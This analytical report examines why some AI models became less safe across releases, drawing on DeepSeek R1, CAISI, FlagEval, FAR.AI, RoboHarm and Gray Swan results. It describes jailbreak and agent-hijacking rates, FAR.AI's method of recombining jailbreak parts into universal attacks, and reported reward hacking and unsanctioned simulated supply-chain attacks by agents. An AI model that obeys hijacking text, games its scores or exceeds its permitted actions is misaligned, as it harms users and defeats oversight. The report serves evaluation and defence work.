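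Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's output), "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's test can't support that claim, because it compared models from different companies that differed in almost every respect. DeepSeek may simply have done less safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, calls R1's weak safety results unsurprising for this reason.

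*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found a similar gap with a different method. R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe replies as OpenAI's o3-mini, and its unsafe replies were often more detailed. But the study also compared R1 with older OpenAI models tested in an earlier round, and GPT-3.5 appeared to be less safe than R1.

### The US government's comparison

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing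 emails and ran malware.

CAISI described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so it had improved on the original R1. Its improvement in resisting this jailbreak was small, however. R1-0528 still answered 94% of requests, so R1 can have been at most 6 points worse.

The press release presented these results as a contest between nations. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, dismissed the evaluation as a "political hit piece" that relied partly on private tests nobody else could reproduce. Hartford makes uncensored models and so has a different interest in the dispute. Hartford does not dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, and attributes this to lower spending on safety training.

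Politics could have influenced which models CAISI chose for comparison. Hansen (2025), a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, noted that the US group did not include Grok. It also left out Google's models. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) shows how much that matters. Its testers sent each model 120 harmful requests in six categories, along with a separate set of jailbreaks. These are the shares that succeeded, for models that reason before answering unless the table indicates otherwise:

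| Model | Weights | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | Open | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Closed | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Open | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | Open | 9.2% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, original version | Open | 30.0% | 63.5% |
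| DeepSeek V3-0324 (no reasoning) | Open | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | Closed | 50.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as badly as the DeepSeek models, and Grok 3 mini did worse. CAISI's figures are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but they do not show a general gap between Chinese and American models.

Filters may also have affected the comparison. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local copies of their weights, so nothing protected them except their training. The weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public, so CAISI must have used a hosted service for those two, which may have had filters. The comparison is realistic for a company choosing between a hosted US model and its own unfiltered copy of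 R1, but it is less suitable for judging how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

Filters probably don't explain most of the gap, though, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model too. If the 8% is an average over all four US models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. That is still far below 94%. The FlagEval results also support this, since none of the jailbreaks worked on gpt-oss.

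### Did R1 get worse than V3?

All of these comparisons are between R1 and other companies' models. A developer whose models have always been less safe than others can do badly in them without having got worse. Showing that DeepSeek's models became less safe requires comparing R1 with V3, which DeepSeek released before R1.

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, so they share their size, architecture and pretraining. They differ only in their post-training, which for R1 included large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Comparing them is therefore more informative than most comparisons of successive models, where everything may have changed at once.

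*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on 200 HarmBench requests without a jailbreak. Meta's Llama-Guard classifier judged 18% of V3's replies and 30% of R1's to be harmful. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 20 percentage points for the increase.

V3 gave 36 harmful answers and R1 gave 60. Half of the increase came from the 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where V3 gave one harmful answer and R1 gave 13. Each model gave one harmful answer across the 19 harassment requests. Like Gemma 3, R1 had become more willing to help with dangerous requests but not noticeably more hateful.

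DeepSeek's own tests agree. The company later added a safety report to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes the model. It wrote 560 questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. It then combined the same questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table gives the share of unsafe replies:

| Test | V3 | R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
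| Plain questions, model alone | 17.6% | 25.2% | +7.6 points |
| Plain questions, with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 8.5% | +3.2 points |
| Jailbreaks, model alone | 36.4% | 85.9% | +49.5 points |
| Jailbreaks, with DeepSeek's filter | 2.3% | 4.3% | +2.0 points |

On plain questions about discrimination, R1 and V3 gave unsafe replies at similar rates, 19.7% and 20.3%. On illegal activity, R1's rate was 28.9%, compared with 17.3% for V3. R1 did worst on jailbreaks, which it resisted far less often than V3 did, though the size of that gap depends on the attack. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested jailbreaks that R1 had written, and they succeeded 72.5% of the time against R1, 66.0% against V3, and more than 70% against both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

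R1 also shows the user its reasoning, which can contain harmful material even when the final answer does not. In DeepSeek's HarmBench tests without the filter, 67% of V3's replies were rated safe. For R1, the figure was 58% when the judge saw only the answer and 35% when the judge also saw the reasoning. DeepSeek attributes much of the poor performance on this test to copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, so these scores exaggerate the danger.

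### How a filter hid the difference

DeepSeek's filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with 11 safety standards. V3 then checks whether the reply breaks any of them, and the system can withdraw the reply.

If a model gives unsafe replies at a rate m, and the filter blocks a share c of them, the rate that users see is

m × (1 − c)

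DeepSeek's figures imply that its filter blocked about 66% of R1's unsafe responses to plain questions and 95% of those to jailbreaks. The filter may catch jailbreaks more often because their unusual wording contains more of the listed keywords. It cut R1's unsafe response rate on jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, only 2 points worse than V3. Users of DeepSeek's official service would hardly have noticed the regression, while people who downloaded the weights and added no filter were fully exposed to it.

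With the filter, the system rejected 27.3% of plain questions, up from 5.6% without it. DeepSeek prefers a safe, informative answer to a rejection, so by its own standard, the filter made the service less useful. A developer's own service also does not guarantee protection. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organization FAR.AI attacked the later DeepSeek V4 Pro through the company's official API, and three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

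### What R1's training can and cannot explain

V3 and R1 share a base model, so R1's regression must have come from post-training rather than from a difference in pretraining or model size. Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, training to follow instructions, does not fit R1 well, because R1 scored slightly lower than V3 on a test of following format instructions (83.3% against 86.1%).

The reasoning training may have weakened refusals that DeepSeek did not reinforce with enough safety examples. The comparison can't confirm this, because DeepSeek also trained the two models on different written examples.

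Other developers have since added safety training to R1. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes versions retrained to refuse harmful requests and reports that they kept the model's reasoning ability. According to Ticong, Huawei and Zhejiang University produced another version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If these results hold up, R1 could have refused harmful requests more reliably without losing its strong reasoning.

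However, part of the improvement may come from a stricter threshold for what the model will answer. In one example from *RealSafe-R1*, a user asks about ways of executing a person. A smaller version of R1 lists methods of capital punishment that governments have used, and the retrained version refuses to answer. An encyclopedia contains the same information, so under many policies this refusal would be an error.

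DeepSeek's later models resisted jailbreaks better. In the FlagEval tests, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time against V3-0324, the March 2025 version of V3, but 39.6% against R1-0528 and 25.0% against V3.1 in its reasoning mode. The reasoning model R1-0528 did better than the non-reasoning V3-0324, although the original R1 had done worse than the original V3.

Compliance with plain harmful requests fell only from 30.8% to 26.7%, a difference of five requests out of 120. CAISI and FlagEval rank the newest models differently. CAISI considered R1-0528 more secure than the later V3.1, while V3.1 did slightly better in FlagEval's tests. The two evaluations used different attacks, which succeeded against R1-0528 on 94% of requests in one and under 40% in the other.

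### Open models with stronger refusals

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model permissive. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had the lowest rates of any model in the FlagEval table, slightly below those of GPT-5. With only 120 requests, the gap between gpt-oss and GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek is far too large to be due to chance. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus also refused most requests. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 on plain requests fell from 30.0% to 9.2% between two open releases of the same size.

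Hartford describes gpt-oss as "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no test results. The claim may be true of attacks that FlagEval did not try. The 0.0% in the table applies only to prompts, not to copies of gpt-oss that users have altered to remove its refusals.

DeepSeek's released weights also contain political restrictions. In December 2025, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested and found about a quarter of the Communist Party's talking points in its Chinese answers. Some of this behavior may come from the Chinese texts the model learned from. But if DeepSeek trained the model to give such answers, it knew how to put lasting restrictions into an open-weight model and gave less attention to restrictions on dangerous requests.

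GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how uneven a single model's refusals can be. CAISI gave it three kinds of test:

- It sent 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- It gave the model 10 longer tasks that required it to develop a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2 refused none of them.
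- It asked sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but many more than the US models.

The cyber results suggest that the model reacts more to openly stated bad intentions than to the task itself, so someone who leaves out the intention may get help. This behavior is defensible because security professionals write exploits to test their own systems, and Anthropic gave a similar reason when it relaxed Fable 5.1's filters for finding flaws in code. The sample is also very small. Even with no refusals in ten tasks, the model's true refusal rate on such tasks could be as high as about 31%.

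The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI again tested the US models with their filters on and the Chinese models without filters, though this time it said so clearly. The results describe the products as people would encounter them, but they cannot show how much of the difference comes from training.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, the weakness that had made DeepSeek's agents unreliable. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. It also resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed US models. An open-weight developer can therefore make progress on one kind of safeguard while barely improving another.

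### Capable models and missing knowledge

Weak refusals matter more as models become more capable. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the simulation had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately included an attack path.

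For that comparison, the institutes switched off the US models' filters to measure what the models could do. The result therefore shows that K3 was less capable than the US models, not that it was less willing to help. In normal use, the US models' filters would be on.

The Decoder suggests that K3 may be relatively weak at hacking because of its training data. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so that output would have contained few examples of advanced hacking for K3 to learn from. This explanation is speculation based on an accusation, and K3 may have been weaker for other reasons.

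A refusal keeps a model from giving out information it learned in training, so removing the refusal makes that information available again. If the model never learned the information, someone who wants it has to add it through further training, which takes more effort and expertise.

### Who should add the safeguards

DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a filter like its own, and published the instructions it gives to V3 to help them do so. It argues that this lets developers choose safety standards that suit their service. Hartford similarly advises companies to test any model themselves, filter its inputs and outputs, and not rely only on trained refusals. Hartford also compares the user of an open model to the owner of a knife or a car, who is responsible for what happens with it.

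Leaving filters to the companies that deploy the model makes sense when those companies want to protect their customers. A school and a security firm need different filters, and each knows its users better than DeepSeek does. But this arrangement does not protect the public from a user who wants to cause harm, because that user has no reason to install a filter. The only remaining safeguards are the model's trained refusals and any gaps in its knowledge.

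A developer's usage rules do not stop such a person either. Mistral has usage rules, but its Pixtral models gave harmful replies to more than half of the prompts in Ford and colleagues' tests.

Training refusals into an open model is useful even if some users can remove them, because many people will use the model as it comes. They include users in a crisis who ask about self-harm, teenagers experimenting at home, and small companies that never think of adding a filter. Refusals also make misuse slightly harder for people who lack the skill to remove them, but they are unlikely to make much difference to a determined group with technical knowledge.

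Open release also has benefits that safety scores don't measure. A company can run the model on its own computers without sending data to the developer. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that open models could help the US military choose among competing suppliers, deploy AI securely and find new uses for it. Independent researchers could retrain R1 only because DeepSeek had published it. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI models tried to break into it in July 2026.

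In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco found that leading closed models also complied with harmful requests when an attacker persisted over several messages, and that single-message tests ranked the models differently from multi-message tests. A closed model's provider can respond by adding a filter, but an open model's publisher can only release a new version, which people may not adopt.

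The extra danger from an open release also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. A model that is well behind adds little danger if a newer hosted model gives the same help, but it adds more if the hosted model has effective filters. Most benefits of openness do not depend on weak refusals. Companies can run gpt-oss privately and researchers can study it, as they can with R1, but gpt-oss refuses far more harmful requests.

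## Developer choice and capability as explanations

Most of these reversals may have happened either because the developer did something that made the model more toxic or permissive, or because the model became more capable and therefore harder to keep safe. Testing the claim that developers' choices caused the reversals requires stating it in a form that evidence could contradict.

### A claim that can fail

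A developer's choice explains a reversal if, with the model's capability held fixed, a different choice would have prevented it. Let H be the rate of harmful replies on a fixed test, C the model's capability, and D everything the developer does that affects safety, including instructions, refusal policy, training and filters. The old model has the rate H(C₀, D₀), and the new one has the higher rate H(C₁, D₁). Choice explains the increase if the developer could have picked some alternative D* for which

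H(C₁, D*) ≤ H(C₀, D₀)

Capability explains the increase if the old safety work protects the stronger model less well:

H(C₁, D₀) > H(C₀, D₀)

Developer choice and greater capability can both explain why the same release gives more harmful replies. Suppose the old model gives harmful replies 10% of the time. Its more capable successor does so 15% of the time with the same safety training, and 5% of the time with twice as much. If the developer releases the 15% version, greater capability raised the rate, but the developer could have prevented the rise with more safety training.

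The alternative D* should be an option that the developer had at the time and that leaves capability and over-refusal roughly unchanged. Without these limits, the developer could prevent any reversal by never releasing the model or by making it refuse everything. The claim fails for a given release if no option within these limits would have brought the rate back down.

Developer choice should count as an explanation only when the developer acted deliberately. Developers determine almost everything about a model before its release, so if every bug and oversight counted as a choice, no reversal could contradict this explanation. xAI deliberately made Grok 4 Fast refuse less. By its own account, it did not mean to reactivate the old instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts, and Anthropic did not mean to leave a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training. These were accidents, even though different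 actions would have prevented them. DeepSeek's weak safety training of R1 looks like an omission, which counts as a deliberate choice only if DeepSeek knew what more it could do and decided against it.

### Four tests of the case for choice

Comparing the same weights under different instructions is the only test that holds capability almost completely fixed. Grok 4 Fast completed many more of SpeechMap's contested requests after xAI edited its prompt, and Claude Fable 5.1 helped with far fewer harmful requests when it had the claude.ai prompt. If xAI's account is right, Grok 3's weights were also the same before and during its antisemitic posts of July 2025. Capability therefore cannot explain the change in behavior in any of these cases. The test cannot show whether capability explains the changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 or R1, because their weights differed from their predecessors'.

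If one developer can protect its model, others with similarly capable models probably could too. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software that recombined the parts into several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

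FAR.AI needed $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field, and $24 to develop one for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against, so it concluded that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology".

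The four models differed in capability, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap in cost. Drawing on the institute's own tests, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly attributes most differences between developers' safeguards to the effort and resources put into them. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss refused far more harmful requests than DeepSeek's models did.

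This test shows that a better option existed, but not that a model got worse. For example, the low price of breaking Grok 4.5 does not show whether earlier versions of Grok cost more to break.

When a more capable successor does better, this suggests that greater capability did not make the earlier model's setback unavoidable. Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 3, and GPT-5.2 Thinking regained what GPT-5.1 Thinking had lost on hate and harassment. The GPT-5 case is stronger evidence of an avoidable setback because OpenAI published the two results only a month apart, so it probably already had the methods it needed when it released GPT-5.1. Google had much longer to develop new methods between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

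General capability affects a model's work on almost every subject, so it does not easily explain a decline limited to one category or variant. GPT-5.2 Instant got worse on hate while GPT-5.2 Thinking improved, and Grok 4.20 completed far more contested requests with reasoning than without it. Gemma 3 became more willing to help with cybercrime and misinformation but not with harassment.

This is the weakest of the four tests, because capabilities can be narrow too. In the appendix to Ford and colleagues' study, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o only on prompts with images. Half of R1's additional harmful answers on HarmBench concerned chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A model that has improved at reading images or at chemistry might well do worse on safety in those areas. GPT-5.2 Instant's decline on hate has no obvious link to a new skill.

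Judging by the tests, developers could probably have prevented several of the reversals without making the models less capable. But Grok 4 Fast is the only model for which there is good evidence that a deliberate decision caused the change, and many of the requests it began to answer were lawful. Google's decision to release Gemini 2.5 Flash despite its worse scores does not explain why the scores fell.

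### How capability could make safety harder

The most plausible form of the capability explanation is that safety work that was enough for one model is too little for a stronger one, so a developer has to keep improving its safeguards just to make each new model as safe as the last. This explanation is compatible with developers having some control over how safe their models are.

Some models became more toxic or more willing to help with harmful requests partly because they got better at following instructions, including hostile ones. Grok 4.20 showed this effect when system prompts encouraged misuse, as InstructGPT had in 2022 when asked for toxic text.

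Stronger models may also be able to write more harmful text. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models without using jailbreaks. They gave each model an apparently legitimate task that required it to write harmful text, such as creating test cases for a program that detects harassment. They scored each model's texts for harmfulness and variety, then compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

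More capable models wrote more varied harmful texts, with a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.018). The correlation between capability and harmfulness was 0.35, which could be due to chance (p = 0.149). Judging by these p-values, the calculation included only about 18 of the models. The squared correlations show that capability accounts for about 30% of the variation in how varied the texts were and 12% in how harmful they were.

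The same paper's comparison within one family, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, is closer to the test that the capability explanation needs, because models that one developer trains at the same time probably receive similar safety training:

| Qwen 3.5 model | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Variety (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 27B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 35B | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 122B | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The 9B model was much less harmful than the others, but harmfulness did not rise with size among the three larger models. The 27B model scored slightly higher than the 35B and 122B models, possibly because it uses all of its weights for each token and they use only some of theirs. Half of the harmfulness score comes from a language model that picks the more harmful of two texts, and it may pick a text just because it is better written.

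### RoboHarm

A more capable agent can also do more damage once it accepts a harmful request. In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which AI models control a pair of robot arms. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes the five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, placing a power bank in water, and pouring containers labeled bleach and ammonia into one cup. The testers made the requests in plain language, without jailbreaks, and gave each model 20 trials per task.

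| Model | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 97 of 100 | 60 | 2 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 80 of 100 | 34 | 20 |
| Ai2's MolmoAct2 | 71 of 100 | 6 | 0 |

The 97% in the headline is GPT-6 Astra's rate, and the average for all three models was 83%. Leong (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that Astra never refused for safety reasons, but Tom's Hardware identifies two refusals, one each on the burner and power bank tasks.

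Fable 5.1 refused every request to stab the doll and attempted every other task. Only the doll request named a violent act, and it was also the only one with a humanlike target, so the test cannot show which feature led to the refusals. Fable 5.1 may also have failed to recognize the other tasks as dangerous, since it received only camera images and a short instruction.

The share of trials that ended in a completed harmful task is

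share of tasks attempted × share of attempts completed

GPT-6 Astra attempted 97% of the tasks and completed 62% of those, or 60% overall. Fable 5.1 attempted 80% and completed 42.5% of those, or 34% overall. If Fable 5.1 had attempted as many tasks as Astra and still completed 42.5% of them, it would have reached 41% overall. So about 7 points of the 26-point gap came from Astra's greater willingness and 19 from its greater skill. MolmoAct2 never refused, but it completed only 6% of the tasks because it controlled the arms poorly. Overheating ended 25 of the 300 trials, but leaving out most of those barely changes the completion rates.

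RoboHarm tested no earlier OpenAI or Anthropic models, so it does not show a regression. In an earlier university study that Lindahl (2025) describes, several language models judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. More capable models can now carry out such plans. Leong reports that a Robocurve cofounder said the models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat window, so their developers' safety training apparently did not carry over to robot control. That looks like an omission, and it matters more as the models become more skilled.

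### Reasoning about a refusal policy

The same skills can make a model safer. A model that follows instructions well can follow a refusal policy, and a model that reasons can work out whether an unusual request falls under it. xAI relied on these skills when it put a refusal policy in Grok 4's prompt, as did OpenAI with Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute lists that method among the measures behind recent improvements in safeguards, along with filters and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* podcast, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, long doubted that developers could stop determined attackers but has become more hopeful, partly because of the rise of reasoning models.

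But the ability to reason does not make a model safe by itself, because capability makes both good and bad instructions more effective. R1 reasoned much better than V3 and gave more harmful answers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* identifies models for which no other model is both more capable and lower-scoring on safety, and most of them are reasoning models. For reasoning to improve safety, a developer has to give the model a policy to reason about and reward it for applying the policy correctly.

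### Competition and release schedules

Another view is that competition between companies matters more than any single decision, because it drives them to build stronger models quickly and leaves less time to make each one safe. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Good tests have also become more expensive, because evaluating a more capable agent takes more computing power.

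If this view is right, capability and safety failures can rise together even if neither causes the other. A company under competitive pressure trains a stronger model and cuts short its safety work, so an outsider who compares the new model with the previous one finds that it is more capable and refuses fewer harmful requests. The pressure also makes the better alternative D* harder to choose, since another month of safety training gives a competitor a month's lead.

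xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Both cases are consistent with competition leading developers to rush, but there is no direct evidence that haste caused any of the reversals. Competition also cannot easily explain why the companies differ so much. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same rivals as xAI and Google, but had far stronger safeguards in FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI also mentions a leading developer that, despite this pressure, delayed a model until it could strengthen its protections in biology and hacking. A common minimum standard, which FAR.AI proposes, would still reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

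### Correlations between capability and safety

If capability largely determined safety, the two should be closely related across many models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) was the first broad attempt to measure this relationship. Its purpose was to identify safety tests that merely measure general ability, because a developer could present better scores on them as progress in safety.

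They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Using principal component analysis, a method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most, they gave each model one capability score. This scale captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score. A positive number means that more capable models were safer:

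| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Avoidance of social bias (three tests) | −0.37, 0.29 and 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three kinds) | −0.28, −0.31 and −0.43 |
| Ethical behavior in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.67 |
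| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three fields) | −0.81, −0.86 and −0.88 |

With 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.39, positive or negative, to be distinguishable from chance. No bias result reaches that level, and only one jailbreak result does. Something other than capability must therefore account for most of the differences on these tests, which are the closest of the group to toxicity and harmful compliance. More capable models clearly knew more about ethics, but they also flattered users more and knew more about weapons. Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable AI is not necessarily safer.

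Their models are now old, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a later study of agents, also found only a weak relationship. It reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 leading models to break their rules, for example by leaking medical records. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

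The researchers then tested 19 models on a selection of the successful attacks and compared the results with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but there were many exceptions. Although o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable, they differed considerably in resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly more secure. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason first made it slightly more resistant, but giving o3-mini more time to reason made almost no difference.

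The UK AI Security Institute's trends report gives an R² of 0.097 for this relationship, so GPQA scores account for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (a correlation of about 0.31). The figure comes from the same competition, as does the identical one in a talk by the institute's Xander Davies (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*), so the three sources amount to one piece of evidence.

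That evidence is also inconclusive. If the calculation covered the 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to +0.7, so capability might make no difference to an agent's resistance or might help quite a lot. The result makes it unlikely that stronger agents are much easier to hijack.

All of these studies compare models from different developers, so they cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of safety work. The richest companies can afford both the largest models and the most safety training, which would make capability appear to improve safety more than it does. The safety scores may also be poor measures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. A better test would be to train several sizes of one model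 on identical safety data and measure how often each gives harmful replies.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

More recent figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on December 1. It covers 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Gray Swan funds these public evaluations itself and publishes the results, but it also sells testing to AI companies. Its partnership with Nvidia did not spare Nvidia's own models, which were among the worst on both of the benchmarks in this table, taken from reports by iAfrica and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

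| Benchmark | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results on reward hacking. Greater capability might explain why leading models did well on both benchmarks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also do a great deal of safety work. The gaps between models are too large to attribute to capability without a comparison that holds safety work fixed. Different Google models had the best results on prompt injection and the highest listed rate of reward hacking, so the developer alone does not predict a model's score.

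Both benchmarks measure whether an agent cheats or obeys an attacker, not whether it produces toxic text or complies with harmful requests. A model that never cheats or obeys an attacker may still write hateful text when a user asks. The tracker also covers content safety, and its results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. It compares current models from different developers, so it will not show regressions until Gray Swan has tested several generations of the same model under the same conditions.

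### Does misbehavior grow or fade with capability?

More capable models did not consistently behave better or worse than their predecessors. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the less capable models before them, while Gemma 4 and GPT-5.2 Thinking did better. On ODCV-Bench, rule-breaking by agents rose in four model families and fell in five. Some people expect misbehavior to grow as models become more capable, and others expect it to fade, but these results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of either prediction.

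Results from a single model can support both predictions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI has trained its models to handle chat requests for years, while long, independent tasks give a capable agent new ways to go wrong.

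Weaker versions of both predictions could still be true. Misbehavior might grow with capability when safety work stays the same, as the smallest Qwen 3.5 model's low scores suggest, but still fall in practice because developers do more safety work. The rate of misbehavior may fall while the damage from each failure rises. If a new model accepts half as many harmful requests as the old one but completes those it accepts twice as often, the number of completed harmful tasks stays the same. A prediction about capability therefore has to specify the kind of misbehavior, whether it is about the rate or the damage, and how much safety work it assumes.

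### The cases compared

The table classifies the main cases as policy changes, losses the developer knowingly accepted, errors, or omissions. "Unknown" means the public evidence does not favor one of these. The evidence column rates how well the evidence identifies the cause, which may be poorly understood even where the decline is clear.

| Case | Kind | Layer that changed | Evidence for the cause | Did the developer reverse it? |
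|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, contested speech | Policy change | System prompt | Fairly strong: tests before and after the edit, probably on the same weights | No known reversal |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | Error | Instructions added by code | Moderate: xAI's own experiments, without figures | Yes, after about 16 hours |
| Claude Opus 4, early versions | Error | Post-training data | Moderate: a known gap, but Anthropic made several fixes | Mostly, before release |
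| DeepSeek R1 | Probably omission | Post-training | Moderate for the layer, weak for the exact cause | Partly, in later models, but old copies remain |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accepted loss | Probably training to follow instructions | Weak: Google's explanation, with no controlled test | No, the June release did worse than the preview |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, hate and harassment | Accepted loss | Unknown | Weak | Yes, in GPT-5.2 Thinking |
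| GPT-5.2 Instant, hate | Unknown | Unknown | Weak | Probably, in later models |
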